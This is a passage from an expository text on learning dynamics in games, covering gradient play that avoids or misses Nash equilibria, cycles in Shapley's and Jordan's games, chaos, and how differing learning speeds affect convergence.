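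Such a point may still be meaningful. In this example, player 2's best reply to any x is y = x. If player 1 counted on that reply, its cost of choosing x would be −x²/2 + 2x² = 3x²/2, which is lowest at the origin. Player 1 would therefore gain by leaving the origin only if player 2 stayed there. This makes the origin a sensible outcome when player 1 commits first and player 2 responds, although Nash equilibrium is defined with the other player's choice held fixed.

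### An equilibrium that repels learners

Now let the costs be

f₁ = x²/2 + 2xy

f₂ = y²/2 + 2xy

The origin is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is strict. If y = 0, player 1's cost is x²/2, so any move away from x = 0 raises it, and the same holds for player 2. Gradient play follows

dx/dt = −x − 2y

dy/dt = −2x − y

with eigenvalues −3 and 1. If the players start with x = y, they converge to the origin. From almost any other start, the difference between x and y grows. Players who start at x = 0.01 and y = −0.01 reach 1 and −1 after about 4.6 units of time.

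Changing the learning speeds does not make the rest point stable. If player 1 learns k times as fast as player 2, the product of the eigenvalues is −3k, which is negative for every positive k, so one eigenvalue is always positive.

In this game, missing the equilibrium at the origin does not hurt the players. If only one player leaves the origin, that player's cost rises, but both players gain if they leave together in opposite directions. Along the line y = −x, each player's cost is −3x²/2, which keeps falling as they move farther away.

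Mazumdar and colleagues proved that gradient play avoids every equilibrium that is a strict saddle, meaning that the Jacobian there has eigenvalues with positive and negative real parts and none with real part zero. If there is no noise and each player uses a small enough constant step size, which may differ between players, the starting points that lead to such an equilibrium form a set of measure zero. Players who start at random, even in a tiny ball around the equilibrium, therefore have probability 0 of converging to it. A second version of the result covers noisy gradients with shrinking step sizes common to all players, and requires the same kind of persistent noise as Pemantle's theorem.

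An equilibrium never repels in every direction, because the eigenvalues of J have the same sum as its diagonal entries, and that sum is negative. When two players each choose one number and J has a nonzero determinant at the equilibrium, the equilibrium is therefore either asymptotically stable or a saddle.

Mazumdar and colleagues state this for any number of players, but their proof overlooks purely imaginary eigenvalues. Suppose three players sit in a ring and player i chooses xᵢ to minimize xᵢ²/2 + 2xᵢxᵢ₊₁, where xᵢ₊₁ is the next player's choice. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are −3 and about ±1.73i, so the players end up circling the equilibrium without getting closer to it or farther away.

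### Zero-sum, potential and general-sum games compared

The example with a non-Nash attractor is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Subtracting y² from f₁ and adding x²/2 to f₂ makes the two costs sum to zero. These changes don't affect either player's incentives or updates, because each term depends only on the other player's choice. The example with the repelling equilibrium is a potential game, in which both players follow the slope of the same function, x²/2 + y²/2 + 2xy. This function has a saddle at the origin.

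| | Is every differential Nash equilibrium asymptotically stable? | Is every point that passes the eigenvalue test an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-player zero-sum games** | Yes | No |
| **Potential games** | No | Yes |
| **General-sum games** | No | No |

In a zero-sum game, the effects that the players have on each other cancel when we measure their distance from the equilibrium. With s = 0 and choices measured from the equilibrium, the linearized equations give

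d(x² + y²)/dt = 2(ax² + dy²)

At a differential Nash equilibrium, a and d are both negative, so the distance always shrinks. Chasnov and colleagues proved that these equilibria remain stable no matter how much faster one player learns than the other. When each player chooses a single number, this follows from the same calculation if we divide the faster player's squared distance by the speed ratio.

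In matching pennies, each player's payoff is linear in their own probability of playing heads, so its second derivative in that probability is zero. The equilibrium, where both players choose heads half the time, is therefore not a differential Nash equilibrium, and the game is not a counterexample. The zero second derivatives are why players who follow their own payoff gradients circle this equilibrium without approaching it.

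In a potential game, the Jacobian is symmetric. Stability requires all its eigenvalues to be negative, which for a symmetric matrix implies that the diagonal entries are negative too. Each player's loss is therefore at a local minimum in their own strategy, holding the other players' strategies fixed. Mazumdar and colleagues showed that if gradient play in such a game converges from a random start, its limit is, apart from exceptional cases, a local minimum of the potential. Gradient play thus avoids equilibria at which the players could lower the potential by changing their strategies together.

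Interaction between the players also has opposite effects in zero-sum and potential games. In a zero-sum game, the opposed part z adds to stability and can even stabilize a point that is not an equilibrium. In the first example, stability requires z² > 2, so the origin becomes unstable if we reduce the coefficient of xy from 2 to 1. In a potential game, the shared part s reduces stability. In the second example, the equilibrium becomes stable if the coefficient falls below 1. General-sum games can contain any mixture of the two parts, so they can have both stable points that are not equilibria and equilibria that are unstable.

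### How often gradient play misses the equilibrium

To find out whether avoided equilibria are rare, Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, generated games at random from a standard class in control theory. In a linear-quadratic game, a state z, here a list of two numbers, evolves according to

z(t + 1) = Az(t) + B₁u₁(t) + B₂u₂(t)

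where uᵢ is player i's control input. Each player sets uᵢ = −Kᵢz and adjusts the two numbers in Kᵢ by gradient descent. Player i's cost is the sum over time of a quadratic function of the state and a quadratic function of uᵢ. A lone player in this setting converges to the best policy by gradient descent.

Mazumdar and colleagues proved that in this class, all players' gradients vanish only at a Nash equilibrium, as long as the policies keep the state bounded and the starting states vary in every direction. If the only equilibrium is a saddle, the players fail to converge to it from almost every nearby starting point, and they have no other rest point at which to settle.

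For each setting of the cost and control parameters, Mazumdar and colleagues drew 1,000 matrices A with entries between 0 and 1. They computed an equilibrium of each game by solving the equations that characterize it, then numerically checked the eigenvalues of the game Jacobian at that equilibrium. The equilibrium was a saddle in 0 to 25 percent of the games, depending on the setting. When player 2's control acted on only one of the two state variables, the share was at least 5 percent for every cost setting they tried, and it peaked at about 25 percent when player 2's weight on control effort was about 0.35.

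In another series, they varied how strongly player 2's control acted on the first state variable and found no saddles. The two series appear to share a setting, where their results seem to disagree, so the percentages are best treated as rough. The percentages also depend on the chosen distribution of games and do not estimate how often the problem occurs in practice. However, they show that the problem is easy to find, even with linear dynamics and only four learned numbers.

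Mazumdar and colleagues then ran gradient descent in two of these games, starting within 0.25 of the equilibrium with a step size of 0.05. In one game, the Jacobian had eigenvalues of −10.88, −2.02, 0.06 and 0.21. Near the equilibrium, the fastest-growing displacement therefore doubles about every 66 updates. In both games, the players moved away from the equilibrium and reached the same limit cycle from different starting points. The time averages of their policies did not converge to the equilibrium either. A version with three players also ended in a cycle.

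## Learning that cycles instead of settling

Mazumdar and colleagues found their limit cycles by simulation. We can follow such a cycle by hand in a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964. Until then, many game theorists had expected fictitious play to reach equilibrium in every game.

### Shapley's game

Two players each choose 1, 2 or 3, with these payoffs:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
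| **1** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **3** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores 1 if the opponent's action is one higher than their own, where 1 counts as one higher than 3. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each action a third of the time, and each expects a payoff of 1/3.

Suppose two players using fictitious play have reached the cell (1, 2), where Row plays 1 and Column plays 2. Row scores in every round and stays. Column would score with 3, but responds to Row's whole record, so it takes a while for 3 to overtake 2. Play then moves to (1, 3), where Column scores and Row does not, until Row switches to 2. The players keep taking turns to switch:

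(1, 2) → (1, 3) → (2, 3) → (2, 1) → (3, 1) → (3, 2) → (1, 2)

The stretches in successive cells get longer. The stretch in (2, 3), for example, ends when Column's action 1 catches up with action 3. At the start of the stretch in (1, 3), action 3 had just drawn level with action 2, which led action 1 by the length of the earlier stretch in (3, 2). Action 3 then pulled further ahead for as long as play stayed in (1, 3). The stretch in (2, 3) has to make up both leads. If Tₖ is the length of the k-th stretch, then, apart from rounding,

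Tₖ₊₁ = Tₖ + Tₖ₋₂

The ratio between the lengths of successive stretches approaches about 1.47, the real solution of r³ = r² + 1. After a stretch of 100 rounds come stretches of about 147, 215, 315, 461 and 676, and each lap takes about 9.9 times as long as the one before. The record of play never settles because each new lap is longer than all the earlier play combined, so each action's share of all rounds keeps swinging between about 13 and 59 percent.

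Both players still do better than in equilibrium. Exactly one of them scores in each cell of the cycle, and their average payoffs swing between about 0.41 and 0.59.

### The temperature below which the equilibrium repels

The equilibrium of Shapley's game is unstable under stochastic fictitious play at some temperatures, which we can calculate for logit responses.

Let x and y list the displacements of Row's and Column's probabilities from 1/3. Near the equilibrium, a logit response to small payoff changes that sum to zero over the three actions changes the probabilities by 1/(3τ) times as much. Row's expected payoff from action a is Column's probability of playing a + 1, and the same holds with the players exchanged, so

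dx(a)/dt = −x(a) + y(a + 1)/(3τ)

dy(a)/dt = −y(a) + x(a + 1)/(3τ)

Shifting every entry of a list by one place, three times over, restores the list, so the eigenvalues of this shift are the cube roots of 1. The root 1 itself belongs to lists with three equal entries. Displacements sum to zero, so only the other two roots matter, −1/2 ± i√3/2. If the players' displacements are equal (y = x), the eigenvalues of the ODE are −1 − 1/(6τ) ± i√3/(6τ). If the displacements are opposite (y = −x), they are

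λ = −1 + 1/(6τ) ± i√3/(6τ)

The four eigenvalues sum to −4, which agrees with the earlier result that each free coordinate contributes −1 to the divergence.

The equilibrium therefore attracts nearby play when the temperature τ is above 1/6 and repels it when τ is lower. At τ = 0.25, the largest real part is −1/3. At τ = 0.1, it is 2/3, so a small displacement doubles in about one unit of time, during which the number of rounds nearly triples. The threshold of 1/6 is specific to payoffs of 0 and 1, and doubling all the payoffs would double the threshold.

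At τ = 1/6, two of the eigenvalues are ±1.73i, which are on the imaginary axis. In a Hopf bifurcation, a pair of complex eigenvalues crosses this axis and a small cycle branches off from the rest point. Leslie and Collins credit Cowan (1992) with showing that the attracting cycle in Shapley's game arises through a Hopf bifurcation under logit responses.

The instability requires the players to move in opposite directions. If they shared one strategy, their displacements would always be equal, and the equilibrium would attract nearby play at every temperature.

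### Jordan's three-player matching pennies

James Jordan's 1993 game has a similar cycle with only two actions per player. In Leslie and Collins's version, player 1 scores 1 by matching player 2, player 2 by matching player 3, and player 3 by failing to match player 1. In the only Nash equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

If all three play heads, only player 3 is losing, so player 3 eventually switches to tails. Player 2 then switches to match player 3, and player 1 switches to match player 2. Once all three play tails, player 3 switches back to heads, and the sequence repeats with heads and tails swapped. Under fictitious play, each stretch between switches is as long as the previous two combined. The ratio of successive stretches therefore approaches the golden ratio, about 1.62, and each full cycle of six stretches takes about 18 times as long as the last.

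With logit responses, when a player's target leans slightly toward heads, the player's response leans 1/(2τ) times as far. Players move toward their responses gradually, so when the leans oscillate, each player lags behind their target and swings less widely than their response. An oscillation sustains itself only if a lean returns in step and at full size after passing through all three players. Player 3's reversal accounts for half a cycle, so each of the three lags must account for a sixth of a cycle. A lag of that length halves the swing, so the response must double it, which requires 1/(2τ) = 2, or τ = 1/4.

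Below this temperature, the three fair coins repel nearby play. Benaïm and Hirsch (1999) proved that at some temperatures an attracting cycle takes over.

The same reasoning explains why ordinary matching pennies is always stable under logit responses. With two players, each player's response would have to lag by a quarter of a turn to sustain a cycle, and a gradual response always lags by less than that.

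### Four ways of not settling

Below the threshold temperatures, both games have an attracting limit cycle. A small change in the payoffs moves the cycle slightly without destroying it.

In zero-sum games, learning often returns near its starting point without being attracted to anything. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that continuous-time regularized learning in these games is Poincaré recurrent, meaning that almost every path comes back arbitrarily close to its start infinitely often. The result holds even if the players use different regularizers, provided the game has an equilibrium that gives every action positive probability. This condition keeps the differences between the actions' scores bounded. As noted earlier, any set of starting scores also keeps its volume as it moves. Infinitely many snapshots of such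 a set cannot fit into a bounded region without overlapping, and an overlap means that some paths have returned to the starting set.

In matching pennies, the returning paths are closed loops, but in larger games they need not be. Suppose two separate pairs of players play matching pennies, and the second pair plays for √2 times the stakes. If all four players follow the gradients of their own payoffs, the ratio of the times the two pairs take to complete a loop is irrational, so the combined path keeps returning close to its start but never repeats exactly.

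Recurrence is fragile. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, made a small change to a recurrent game and obtained an attracting set that contains no rest point. Player 1 chooses x to minimize, and player 2 chooses y to maximize, the function

Φ(x, y) = xy + ε(y²/2 − y⁴/4)

Gradient play follows

dx/dt = −y

dy/dt = x + ε(y − y³)

With ε = 0, the players move in circles around the origin. With a small positive ε, the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate 2ε(y² − y⁴). Over a circle of radius R this averages ε(R² − 3R⁴/4), which is positive if R² is below 4/3 and negative if above. From almost every starting point, play therefore approaches a loop of radius about 1.15. The only rest point is the origin, which is unstable.

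Shapley's limit cycle contains no rest point either, so this is not really a separate kind of attractor. More importantly, the loop also traps algorithms that reach the origin when ε = 0, such as extragradient methods, which take a trial step and then use the gradient found there. Hsieh and colleagues proved that, with suitably shrinking steps, these methods and several others follow the same ODE as plain gradient play. With a constant step γ, however, the extragradient method pulls inward near the origin at a rate of about γ/2, against an outward push of about ε/2, so it still reaches the origin if γ is larger than ε.

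This example has no equilibrium for the players to reach. At the origin, player 2 is trying to maximize but is at a local minimum. A second example has an asymptotically stable rest point near x = 0.08, y = 0.41, surrounded by an unstable cycle. Players who start outside the cycle do not reach the point. The second derivative of Φ in y is about 0.37 there, so player 2 would gain by moving alone. The point is therefore another stable non-equilibrium of the kind described earlier, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable. Whether such cycles occur in the training of large neural networks is an open question.

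Learning can also be chaotic, meaning it stays bounded but tiny differences in starting point grow until two runs have little in common. Sparrow, van Strien and Harris (2007), in *Fictitious Play in 3x3 Games*, found chaos in a family of games that includes Shapley's. Row earns 1 for copying Column and c for playing one action ahead of Column in cyclic order. Column earns 1 for playing one ahead of Row and loses c for copying Row. At c = 0, this is Shapley's game with one player's actions relabeled.

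When c is zero or negative, Shapley's cycle attracts almost every path. As c rises toward 0.618, the cycle shrinks to the equilibrium, and at 0.618 the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game after rescaling the payoffs. Above 0.618, play becomes chaotic, and players switch back and forth between actions a huge number of times. Beyond a second critical value, another cycle attracts nearby paths. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 games* (2009) gives its order of play as (1, 3), (1, 2), (3, 2), (3, 1), (2, 1), (2, 3).

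Long-run behavior can be even more complicated. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (Soleymani, Farina and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 proof by Andrade and coauthors that no-regret learning can simulate universal computation.

### Oscillation from overshooting best replies

Players can also oscillate because they adjust too far at once. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, studied players who see only a shared state and their own past actions, and who each act as if they were alone. Each player fits a linear model of the state by least squares, computes the best policy for that model, and uses it, with some random exploration, for a period λ times as long as the last. Although the fitted model is wrong, it absorbs the effect of the other players' policies, so each new policy is roughly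 a best reply to the others' previous ones.

Chu and colleagues proved that the policies converge to the Nash equilibrium if it is stable under repeated best replies. If each round of replies multiplies the distance from equilibrium by ζ < 1, then after t steps, or about ln t/ln λ periods, the distance has shrunk like t^(ln ζ/ln λ), unless the estimation error, of order t^(−1/4), is larger. With λ = 2 and ζ = 0.9, the rate is only about t^(−0.15). In numerical experiments where the equilibrium was not globally stable, the policies could keep oscillating.

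A simplified version of their main application, competition between firms that choose how much to produce, shows how this can happen. Let the price fall by 1 for each extra unit sold, and let a firm's cost be q²/2 plus an amount proportional to its output q. A firm's best reply then falls by a third of a unit for each extra unit its rivals produce. If n firms all produce more than their equilibrium output by the same amount, their next replies differ from equilibrium by −(n − 1)/3 times that amount. With two firms, the error shrinks to a third of its size each round. With four, it changes sign each round without shrinking, and with five, it grows by a third each round until it reaches some limit on output.

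In this market, the firms could avoid the oscillation by moving only part of the way to their best replies. If five firms each move halfway, their common error shrinks to a sixth of its size each time. The ODE for gradual best replies is stable for any number of firms in this market. In Shapley's game at low temperature, however, the ODE itself cycles, so smaller steps do not help.

### When time averages still carry information

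The time average of cyclic play is informative if each new cycle becomes a negligible share of all play so far. *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (2022) analyzes Shapley's game using continuous-time fictitious play, in which the frequencies at time t move toward the current best replies at a rate of 1/t. Under this process, every cycle in matching pennies takes the same time, so the average converges to the equilibrium. In Shapley's game, the latest cycle always accounts for about 90 percent of all play so far, so the average keeps moving around a six-sided loop, the Shapley polygon. In Jordan's game, the latest cycle's share is about 94 percent.

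Under the replicator equation, strategies in Shapley's game similarly approach a loop through the six cells, staying longer at each cell on every lap. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer showed in 1995 that the strategies' time average also approaches the Shapley polygon.

If the players instead discount old play at a constant rate, as they do with a constant step size, the laps stop growing and the average over many laps converges. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins proposed this average, which they called the TASP (time average of the Shapley polygon), as a prediction for games with unstable equilibria. In Shapley's game, the TASP puts weight 1/3 on each action by symmetry, as the Nash equilibrium does. But the players spend all their time in cells where one of them scores, so each earns 1/2 on average instead of the equilibrium payoff of 1/3. To calculate the payoffs, we need to know how often each pair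 of actions is played, not just how often each player uses each action.

Outside zero-sum games, no-regret learning guarantees only that joint play approaches the coarse correlated equilibria. Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disc Game Dynamics* that these equilibria may consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, which always earn less than some alternative. Averages can also mislead in games with continuous choices. In the second example by Hsieh and colleagues, the time average settles at a point that is not even a rest point.

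### Computing which cycles are stable

Until recently, proofs that a particular cycle is stable relied on special features of each game. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou) gave a general test for such stability under best-response dynamics, which is continuous-time fictitious play with the speed rescaled.

The test tracks each action's score, the running total of payoffs that regularized learning uses. Scores grow at constant rates between switches, so the scores at one switch are a fixed matrix times the scores at the previous switch. Multiplying these matrices around the cycle gives one matrix for a whole lap. The cycle is stable if this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue that is real and above 1, and if a path starting at the corresponding eigenvector visits the cells in the right order and spends some time in each.

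The matrix has one row for each action of each player, so it has six rows in both Shapley's and Jordan's games. Its largest eigenvalue is the factor by which each lap lengthens, about 9.9 in Shapley's game and 17.9 in Jordan's. In matching pennies this eigenvalue is 1, and players keep following the cycle, but no single loop attracts them.

Biggar and Papadimitriou proved that a cycle is stable under best-response dynamics exactly when it is stable under the replicator equation. When the actions' cumulative payoffs are far apart, the replicator strategy puts nearly all its weight on the action with the highest cumulative payoff. As these payoffs grow, the two rules therefore produce almost the same cumulative payoffs after each trip around the cycle.

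Some cycles can be shown to be stable from the signs of the payoff differences alone, however large or small those differences are. In a graph of the game's cells, an arrow runs from one cell to another whenever a single player can switch between them without earning less. If no arrow leads out of a cycle, the cycle is stable under best-response dynamics and an attractor of the replicator equation, except that a four-cell cycle attracts only as part of the two-by-two game it spans. Jordan's cycle satisfies this condition, since in each of its six cells only the losing player has a reason to switch.

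Shapley's payoffs do not quite satisfy this condition, because in (1, 2) Column can switch from 2 to 1 and still earn zero, and this tie counts as an outgoing arrow. The eigenvalue test still shows that the cycle is stable. *What preferences can—and cannot—predict in multi-agent online learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) uses a version of the game without ties. The player who scored 1 now gets 2, the other gets 1, and both get 0 if they choose the same action. The cycle then has no outgoing arrows, and the same calculation gives a threshold temperature of 1/2 instead of 1/6.

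The eigenvalue test takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle. Finding a stable cycle may be much harder. Biggar and Papadimitriou place the search problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and leave open whether it can be solved in polynomial time. They also note that a repeating sequence may visit the same cell several times and that its length has no known bound in the size of the game. The NP result therefore seems to require a sequence short enough to write down.

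A condition from Abbadi and colleagues also covers sets of cells that are not cycles. For each pair of a cell inside the set and a cell outside it, the condition sums what each player would gain by switching alone from their action in the inside cell to their action in the outside cell. If this sum is never positive and no arrow leads out of the set, the mixed strategies that use only cells in the set form an attractor of the replicator equation. Checking this takes polynomial time, given the full payoff table. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

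### Cycles as a prediction

Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer considered the Shapley polygon a much better candidate for the game's solution than its unstable equilibrium. In 2019, Papadimitriou and Piliouras proposed defining the "meaning" of any game by the stable outcomes of learning, including cycles, instead of by Nash equilibrium.

Equilibria leave out much of what learners do. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) describes games in which even approximate equilibria do not account for all long-run behavior. According to *Swim till You Sink* (2024), none of the dynamics that economists have proposed converges consistently to Nash equilibrium, and impossibility theorems show that large classes of learning rules cannot. Equilibrium can also be a poor predictor of payoffs. On Jordan's cycle, two of the three players score in every round, while an average of 1.5 score at equilibrium. Kleinberg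 and coauthors showed in 2011 that in a family of games like Jordan's, payoffs on the cycle can exceed equilibrium payoffs by an arbitrarily large factor.

The two predictions often agree. Abbadi and colleagues consider games without ties in which, from every cell, some sequence of profitable switches leads to an equilibrium in single actions. In these games, the smallest attractors of the replicator equation are exactly the strict Nash equilibria. They cite a result by Johnston and coauthors that, among games with at least one equilibrium in single actions, the share with such a sequence from every cell approaches 1 as players are added, provided that each player has few actions.

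Biggar and Shames, in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022), set out three requirements for a replacement: almost all starting points should converge to it and stay there, it should exist in every game, and computers should be able to find it efficiently. They observe that the set of all possible strategies meets these requirements but is uninformative.

*Chain components* group together points that learning can travel between with the help of arbitrarily small jumps. In zero-sum games, they can be too large to be informative. *α-Rank* (2019), which applies these ideas to ranking agents, acknowledges that the replicator equation in matching pennies has a single chain component containing every possible strategy. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) extends this result to every zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all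 actions. Nash equilibrium is far more informative in these games because it gives the players' time-averaged strategies and expected payoffs.

Chain components are also sensitive to small changes in the dynamics. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* concedes this and recommends a coarser division of the strategy space. Another simplification is to use only the arrows between cells and predict that play ends in a smallest set that no arrow leaves. But Abbadi and colleagues constructed a game with three players and two actions each in which such a set contains seven of the eight cells and is still unstable. Near a point where two players randomize, the third gains on average by switching actions, which also puts some weight on the eighth cell. They also give four games with identical arrows that differ in a single payoff, but their learning paths end in different places.

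A prediction based on dynamics also depends on the learning rule. In Shapley's game, players can settle at the equilibrium at temperature 0.2 and cycle at 0.1, but players whose learning speeds differ enough settle at both temperatures. The prediction is more robust when best-response and replicator dynamics agree, but they agree only for particular rules and for stable cycles.

A player who notices a cycle can exploit it. Suppose Row keeps using fictitious play in Shapley's game while Column replies to Row's last action. Column then scores in every round except when Row switches actions, and Row scores only in those rounds. A cycle is therefore a good prediction for learners who follow a fixed rule, but players who understand the cycle have a reason to leave it, whereas players who know they are at a Nash equilibrium have no reason to deviate.

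## Players that learn at different speeds

The cycles in Shapley's and Jordan's games arise when all players adjust at the same speed. If one player learns much faster than another, the slower player faces an opponent who has already adapted to its current strategy, and play can converge instead of cycling. The difference in speed can also change which point the players converge to and who benefits.

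### One timescale per player

Leslie and Collins gave each player a separate speed in a variant of their payoff-only algorithm. Every player still updates the estimated values of their actions with the fastest step, aₙ, but player i now moves their strategy with a step size bᵢ,ₙ of their own:

πᵢ ← πᵢ + bᵢ,ₙ [βᵢ(Qᵢ) − πᵢ]

Player 1 is the slowest and player N the fastest. The step size of any slower player, divided by that of any faster one, goes to zero, and so does every bᵢ,ₙ/aₙ. The theorem for several timescales then applies. With two players it needs no further condition on the game. Player 2's strategy stays close to β₂(π₁), and player 1 follows

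dπ₁/dt = β₁(β₂(π₁)) − π₁

With more players, β₂(π₁) becomes the list of strategies at which all the faster players settle while player 1's strategy is fixed. This requires every player between the slowest and the fastest to have a single stable target. As shown earlier, that condition can fail in partnership games.

The rest points of the slow equation are the Nash distributions, so having the players learn at different speeds changes only the stability of these points. In matching pennies at temperature τ = 0.1, players with equal speeds spiral inward with eigenvalues −1 ± 10i. If Column instead responds instantly, the difference x between Row's probability of heads and 1/2 follows dx/dt = −x − x/τ² near equilibrium. The eigenvalue is then −101, and play converges without spiraling.

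For two-player zero-sum games, Leslie and Collins proved convergence with a function of the slow player's strategy alone:

W(π₁) = r(π₁, β₂(π₁)) + τv₁(π₁) − τv₂(β₂(π₁))

Here r is player 1's payoff. Player 2's reply minimizes r − τv₂, so a small change in that reply has no first-order effect on W. Player 1 therefore raises W by moving toward the smooth best response to the current reply. The same argument works in a two-player partnership game, where the last term changes sign, because player 2's reply then maximizes r + τv₂.

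### Why Jordan's and Shapley's games now converge

Leslie and Collins extended Jordan's game to N players in a ring. Each player scores by matching the next one, except player N, who scores by not matching player 1. If player 1's strategy is held fixed, player N has a fixed strategy to respond to. Once player N has settled, so does player N − 1, and so on back to player 2. None of these players can affect the strategy they are responding to, because their influence could only travel around the ring through player 1, whose strategy is fixed. The condition on the players in between therefore holds.

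Suppose that player 1 favors heads. Player N then favors tails, and so does every player back to player 2, so player 1's best response also favors tails. Player 1's probability of heads falls whenever it is above one half and rises whenever it is below. Play therefore converges to the fair coins from every starting point, at every temperature. The proof assumes only that a smooth best response gives the better action the higher probability, and it holds for any assignment of speeds to players.

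In Shapley's game, the slow player (player 1) has three actions whose probabilities sum to one, so its strategy moves in a plane. For logit responses, Leslie and Collins calculated the divergence of the slow equation, which is the rate at which a small area of starting points grows. The term −π₁ contributes −2, and the combined reply β₁(β₂(π₁)) contributes the sum of three terms. At most one of these three can be positive, and a negative term always outweighs it, so the divergence is at most −2 everywhere.

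Negative divergence rules out cycles because it shrinks every area, whereas the region inside a closed loop would keep its area if a path followed the loop. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a path that stays in a bounded part of the plane must approach a rest point if it cannot approach a loop or a ring of rest points joined by paths. Shapley's game has only one Nash distribution, so every path converges to it, and so does the algorithm, with probability 1.

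The proof depends on the slow player's strategy having only two free coordinates. When the players learn at equal speeds, their strategies together have four, and play cycles at low temperature even though the divergence is −4. Negative divergence makes volumes shrink, but this does not rule out a cycle in four dimensions, because a loop there encloses no volume.

### How much faster one player must be

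These proofs assume that the speed ratio grows without limit. For a fixed ratio, we can calculate when the equilibrium of Shapley's game attracts nearby play. Let player 2 learn k times as fast as player 1, and let κ = 1/(3τ), the factor by which a logit response magnifies a small displacement of the opponent. With x and y again the displacements from equilibrium,

dx(a)/dt = −x(a) + κy(a + 1)

dy(a)/dt = k[−y(a) + κx(a + 1)]

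Each of the two complex cube roots of 1, written s, gives a pair of eigenvalues that solve

(λ + 1)(λ + k) = kκ²s²

where s² is −1/2 ± i√3/2. Expanding gives λ² + (1 + k)λ + k(1 − κ²s²) = 0. Both roots of an equation λ² + aλ + b = 0, with a real and positive and b complex, have negative real parts exactly when a² times the real part of b exceeds the square of its imaginary part. The equilibrium is therefore asymptotically stable when

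(1 + k)²/k > 0.75κ⁴/(1 + κ²/2)

At k = 1, this gives the threshold temperature of 1/6 found earlier. Replacing k with 1/k leaves the left side unchanged, so it doesn't matter which player learns faster. At low temperatures the required ratio is about 1/(6τ²) − 5, so halving the temperature increases it by a factor of roughly four or more.

| Temperature | Speed ratio needed | Rounds until the ratio n^0.2 reaches it |
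|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 250,000 |
| 0.05 | 62 | 900 million |
| 0.01 | 1,660 | about 10¹⁶ |

The last column assumes step sizes of n^−0.6 for the estimates, n^−0.8 for the fast player's strategy and 1/n for the slow player's. It ignores the lag in the estimates, which would probably lengthen the wait. The formula also applies only near the equilibrium, so players who start far away might still cycle at a ratio just above the threshold.

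For Jordan's game with three players who learn at speeds v₁, v₂ and v₃, the corresponding condition for the fair coins is

(v₁ + v₂ + v₃)(1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + 1/v₃) > 1 + 1/(8τ³)

When all three players learn at the same speed, the left side is 9, which gives the threshold of 1/4. At temperature 0.1, the right side is 126, and the condition holds if one player learns about 61 times as fast as the other two.

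Players might have no way to agree on who learns faster. Leslie and Collins suggest that each player draw an exponent ρ at random between 0.5 and 1 and use strategy steps of n^−ρ. Two such draws differ with probability 1. Each player's estimates must still move faster than that player's own strategy, but the players need no other coordination. This is enough for Shapley's game in the limit, but the time it takes depends on the draws. If both draws are uniform, the exponents differ by 1/6 on average, which makes one player's steps 12 times as large as the other's after about three million rounds. About one pair in five draws exponents less than 0.05 apart and needs more than 10²¹ rounds to reach the same ratio.

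### A game that no speed ratio can fix

Leslie and Collins reported that they had been unable to prove a general convergence theorem for two-player games. A game with five actions arranged in a circle shows that such a theorem cannot hold for logit responses at every temperature. Player 2 earns 1 for choosing the same action as player 1. Player 1 earns 1 for choosing the action just before player 2's, where action 5 comes just before action 1. All other payoffs are zero.

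The only Nash distribution is uniform for both players. Player 1 uses some action at least as often as any other. That action earns player 2 the most, so player 2 also uses it most. The action just before it then earns player 1 the most, so player 1 must use that action as often as the first. Repeating the argument around the circle shows that both players use all five actions equally often.

Near this point, a logit response magnifies displacements by κ = 1/(5τ). Player 2 copies player 1's displacement, and player 1 responds with the same pattern shifted by one action. The eigenvalues of this shift are the fifth roots of 1, so for the slow player, λ = −1 + κ²s, where s is one of the four complex fifth roots. The pair with the largest real part has

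λ = −1 + κ²(cos 72° ± i sin 72°)

Since cos 72° is about 0.309, the real part of λ is positive when κ² exceeds 3.24, or at temperatures below about 0.111. At temperature 0.1, κ² = 4 and λ is about 0.236 ± 3.80i, so a small displacement of the slow player doubles about every 2.9 units of time.

For a fixed speed ratio k, the eigenvalues solve (λ + 1)(λ + k) = kκ²s. By the same test as before, stability requires the real part of k(1 − κ²s) to be positive. Below temperature 0.111, this real part is negative for every k, so the equilibrium repels nearby play. Since the slow equation has no other rest point, from almost every starting point the slow player never stops moving.

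Having one player learn faster than the other helps stabilize the equilibrium in a narrow band of temperatures. At equal speeds, the equilibrium is unstable below temperature 0.162. At 0.12, it becomes stable if one player learns at least about 47 times as fast as the other, and the required ratio grows without limit as the temperature falls toward 0.111.

The five-action game differs from Shapley's game in how far the two replies together rotate the slow player's displacement from equilibrium. In Shapley's game the rotation is 120 degrees, so the reply points partly back toward equilibrium, and magnifying it strengthens the pull. In the five-action game the rotation is 72 degrees, so the reply points partly outward. With four actions it would be exactly 90 degrees, and the slow player's equilibrium would be stable to small displacements at every temperature. Five is therefore the smallest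 number of actions for which separating the players' speeds can fail to stabilize the equilibrium of this cyclic game.

### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

A slow player whose opponent always plays a best reply is much like a player who moves first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a choice x, and a follower observes it and plays a best reply s(x). The leader picks the x that minimizes f₁(x, s(x)), taking into account how the reply depends on x. At a Nash equilibrium, each player instead treats the other's choice as fixed.

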